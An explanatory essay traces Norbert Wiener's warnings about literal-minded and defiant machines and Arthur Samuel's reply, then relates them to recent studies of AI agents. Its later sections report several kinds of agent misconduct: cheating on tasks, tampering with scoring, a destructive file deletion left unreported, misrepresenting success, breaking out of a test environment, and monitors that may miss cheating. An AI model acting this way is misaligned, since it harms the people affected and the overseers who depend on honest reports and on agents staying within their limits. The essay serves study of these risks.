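A sergeant major brings a talisman home from India. It grants three wishes to each of three people. The first owner's third wish was for death, and the sergeant major says his own experiences with it were too terrible to describe. A friend takes the talisman anyway and wishes for £200. Soon an official arrives from the factory where the friend's son works. The machinery has killed the son, and the company, which admits no responsibility, is sending £200. The friend wishes for his son to come back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away.

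The father got the money he wished for. He also wanted his son to stay alive, but nobody wishing for money would think to say so. A person asked for money would understand this without being told. Wiener feared that a machine would have only the part of the wish that somebody had put on its tape.

The comparison with the monkey's paw makes machines seem a little worse than they are. In Jacobs's story, a holy man put a spell on the paw to teach people not to interfere with fate, so the wishes are meant to end badly. A computer has no such purpose, and does harm only when a harmful course happens to score well by the measure its owner chose.

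### The genie

Wiener also warned about machines that learn. In a passage that VICE quoted, he wrote that any independence people give such a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He compared these machines to genies that will not willingly go back in the bottle, and added that we have no reason to expect them to be well disposed to us.

The image of the genie in the bottle comes from the *Arabian Nights*. A fisherman breaks the seal on a bottle and finds that the genie inside has vowed to kill him. He tricks the genie into climbing back in by pretending not to believe that something so large could fit inside. Wiener's word "willingly" allows for such a trick, but an owner shouldn't count on outwitting a machine that engineers have built to be clever.

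In plain terms, Wiener claimed that people may be unable to take back the independence they give a machine, and that it will have no goodwill toward them unless somebody manages to build it in. The passage doesn't explain why a machine would resist. A boiler controller that learns would not, because it can change the number in its rule but still aims at 150 °C. A machine would defy its owner only if experience changed its goal, or if it treated the owner's interference as another obstacle, like scale in the pipes.

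Wiener wavered on this question. Samuel quotes a 1952 paper in which Wiener wrote that machines were dangerous only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had an independent will. This view kept his warning about the monkey's paw, which grants foolish wishes literally, but dropped the one about the genie, which defies its owner. He had returned to the genie warning by 1960, perhaps because a computer had meanwhile learned to beat its own programmer at checkers.

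### What humility asks for

Wiener ends the essay by saying that people can either be humble and "live a good life with the aid of the machines", as Freethink quotes it, or "be arrogant and die".

Wiener wanted people to be humble about their own wishes, because he thought anyone with the power to get whatever they want is more likely to use that power stupidly than intelligently. A humble owner would question an order before giving it to a machine, and would hesitate to let a learning machine run unsupervised.

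In a February 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". He also said in the interview, which appears in Ironic Sans' *Norbert Wiener’s Magazines*, that if we "worship the machine" and leave everything to it, we are to blame for the trouble. He didn't want people to defer to machines, but he wasn't telling them to give machines up either, since he expected the humble to live well with their help.

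This is thin practical advice, because a factory owner can't learn from it how much independence is too much or who should be able to stop the machine. Humility was Wiener's attitude to technology in general. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* lists his warnings about water shortages, antibiotic resistance and nuclear accidents alongside those about automation. The 1960 article is more useful, because he explained there how an owner with an off switch could still lose control.

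### Six months of bottles

Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory makes an enormous stock of bottles that can't be sold, which bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier.

For example, suppose customers buy 60,000 bottles a day at 10 cents each, and each bottle costs 5 cents to make. A factory that makes 60,000 bottles a day makes a $3,000 daily profit. But the computer is instructed to make as many bottles as possible, so it raises output to 200,000. The factory now spends $10,000 a day and takes in only $6,000, so it loses $4,000 a day, and 140,000 unsold bottles go to the warehouse daily.

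| When the owner finds out | Unsold bottles | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 980,000 | $28,000 |
| After 30 days | 4.2 million | $120,000 |
| After 180 days | 25.2 million | $720,000 |

If the owner has $500,000 in the bank, a weekly look at the warehouse saves the business. Waiting for the half-yearly accounts does not.

The factory's feedback works, but its instruments count bottles made, not bottles sold. Maximum output was a sensible goal while customers wanted more bottles than the factory could make. Wiener noticed a similar weakness in checkers programs, which played clumsily at the end of a game because they kept to a strategy that suited a crowded board. The owner can change the computer's instructions, but if the new goal is to sell as many bottles as possible, the computer may price them at a cent each.

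The owner could have switched the factory off on any of those 180 days, but the power to stop a machine is useless to somebody who doesn't know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared this position to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles may be healthy but the patient cannot stand, because the brain gets no signals about where the body is.

A faster machine makes this worse. At two million bottles a day, the factory would lose $94,000 a day, and the owner would run out of money on the sixth day, before the first weekly check. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines has to improve as fast as the machines' performance. He granted that people can probably work out how any machine behaves eventually, but they may do so only after the machine has finished, much as a car can hit a wall before the driver reacts. Learning adds to the delay, because the designer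 of a program that adjusts its own strategy knows less about how it reaches its decisions.

### Winning on points

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the button in a push-button war. They could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train a machine would probably wipe out humanity. They would have to learn from war games, which need rules for deciding who has won. If those rules don't match what the country actually wants, the machine may secure "a nominal victory on points" even if the country does not survive.

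Freethink's summary of the 1949 essay includes the war machine and the bankrupt factory. But its quotation about war matches the 1960 article almost word for word, so Freethink may have mixed up the two texts.

Wiener also argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both subservient and intelligent enough to be useful, but he supposed that many clever Greek slaves had dominated duller Roman masters. His comparison of machines to slaves is weak in one respect, because enslaved Greeks had wishes that conflicted with their masters' and a machine need not have any wishes.

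The bottle factory is a better example of the conflict. A computer intelligent enough to be really useful would detect that the warehouse was full and stop production, against its orders. An owner who wants this has to let the computer judge which orders to take literally. Wiener used his genie to warn about this kind of independence, so the obvious way to prevent excessive obedience also increases the risk that the computer will defy its owner.

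### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* has an abridged text. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from occasional malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. He thought anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or regard people as equally mechanical. Given his view of the nervous system, Wiener might not have objected much to the second option.

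Samuel's reply is hardly an objection to the monkey's paw argument. He wrote of the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance", but intentions and specifications can differ. The bottle factory has no will and does only what its owner specified, but the owner specified making bottles when the intention was to make money. Samuel could fairly have said that engineers find and correct such ordinary human errors all the time. That is a good answer if they have enough time, so Wiener's point about speed matters more here than his fairy tales.

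Samuel's objection to the genie comparison was stronger. But Wiener's best example of a machine escaping its maker's control was Samuel's own program. In a 1959 paper, Samuel had reported that a computer could learn to beat the person who programmed it after 8 or 10 hours of play. It started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features of the game that might matter. Nobody told it how much each feature should count, or even whether it was good or bad, so the program found a winning strategy that no one had given it. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, granted that a computer in a sense does "only what it is told to do", but pointed out that people can tell it to search for solutions they don't know.

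Still, winning at checkers remained the only goal of Samuel's program. In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener compared Samuel to God playing against the Devil for the soul of Job, and asked whether a creator can play "a significant game" with his own creature. Samuel's program shows that a creator can play such a game and lose. But losing to the program doesn't mean its programmer has lost control of it, since he built it to win.

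Samuel was right that the machines of 1960 were not genies. But his argument depends on a programmer writing down the machine's goal, and developers of the most capable machines no longer do that.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in 1981 he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Samuel considered the fears largely unjustified, and at the time there was little evidence against him.

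Jonah Sinick, who thought Wiener had been wrong about unemployment, was more impressed by the 1960 article. In 2013 he set out passages from it that overlapped strongly with recent writing on the risks of AI. He compared one to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", in which somebody asks a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her out. Sinick also saw an overlap with a debate about whether people would build AI as a tool that gives advice or as an agent that acts on its own. The resemblance doesn't establish that Wiener influenced these writers. It also isn't evidence that he was right, since they too were reasoning about machines that nobody had built yet, though people have since built some.

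### How literal are current models?

Wiener expected machines to miss what people want but don't say. In a passage from *God and Golem, Inc.* quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he worried about an "inexorable machine" that people must ask the right questions in advance. Current chatbots, however, often give sensible answers to badly put questions. Someone who asks one how to raise £200 by Friday will probably get suggestions such as selling a bicycle or working an extra shift. The chatbot won't propose the death of a son, even though the user didn't rule it out, because chatbots pick up much of what people want and don't say from the text they train on.

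Agents, which are models that carry out whole tasks with little supervision, are less reassuring. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose job was to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. As in the bottle factory example, the agent did its job by sacrificing something the request hadn't mentioned.

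Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scoring and crossing forbidden boundaries as cheating, so its percentages include both cases where a model obeyed its instructions literally and cases where it disobeyed them. The differences between models matter for both of Wiener's arguments. Google also makes Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, so machines that learn do not inevitably cheat at a high rate.

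Figures from everyday use are closer to the low end. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them, a rate that would get a human programmer fired.

The wording of a request can make cheating much worse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When told that any work passing the visible tests would count as acceptable, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anything from a teammate. Wiener's war machine would have won in much the same way as OpenAI's o3 model, which Palisade Research told to win a chess game against a program it couldn't beat. According to Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, the model tampered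 with the game in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game.

### Models that know the rules

Machines often produce these monkey's-paw results even when they understand what people want. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on cheating in its cybersecurity tests. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI counted only actions that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. All five models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when asked about it afterwards they called it wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes one model that raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out.

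This is disobedience, so it supports Wiener's argument about the genie. But the monkey's paw may still explain why it happens. Developers train agents partly by rewarding results, often with an automatic check. Like a wish made on the paw, the check is applied literally, so if cheating passes it, training makes cheating more likely, whatever the developers meant. The result can be a model that understands what people want and sometimes disregards it.

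An incident in July 2026 fits this explanation. A group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news story *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

Bad habits can also spread from one task to another. InternetUA cites research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. Vaid found a similar effect in agents that had only watched a teammate get away with cheating. On a new problem, 70% of them cheated, against 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. The difference came from their experience, as Wiener's argument about learning machines would suggest. Samuel's reply no longer works here because, although everything in these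 models came from what people put in, no programmer specified cheating and the developers didn't know they had put it there.

Better habits can spread too, which counts against Wiener's comparison of learning machines to a genie. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that they had trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior then fell to about zero on a test that used very different fictional dilemmas. Wiener saw no reason to expect goodwill from a learning machine, but this result is some evidence that developers can train a version of it. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, they improved the score they were targeting but not the model's behavior in separate audits.

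Wiener's point about speed has held up well. Agents produce long records of reasoning and actions, and AISI used another language model to check them at scale. AISI treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder, AISI expects more capable models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.
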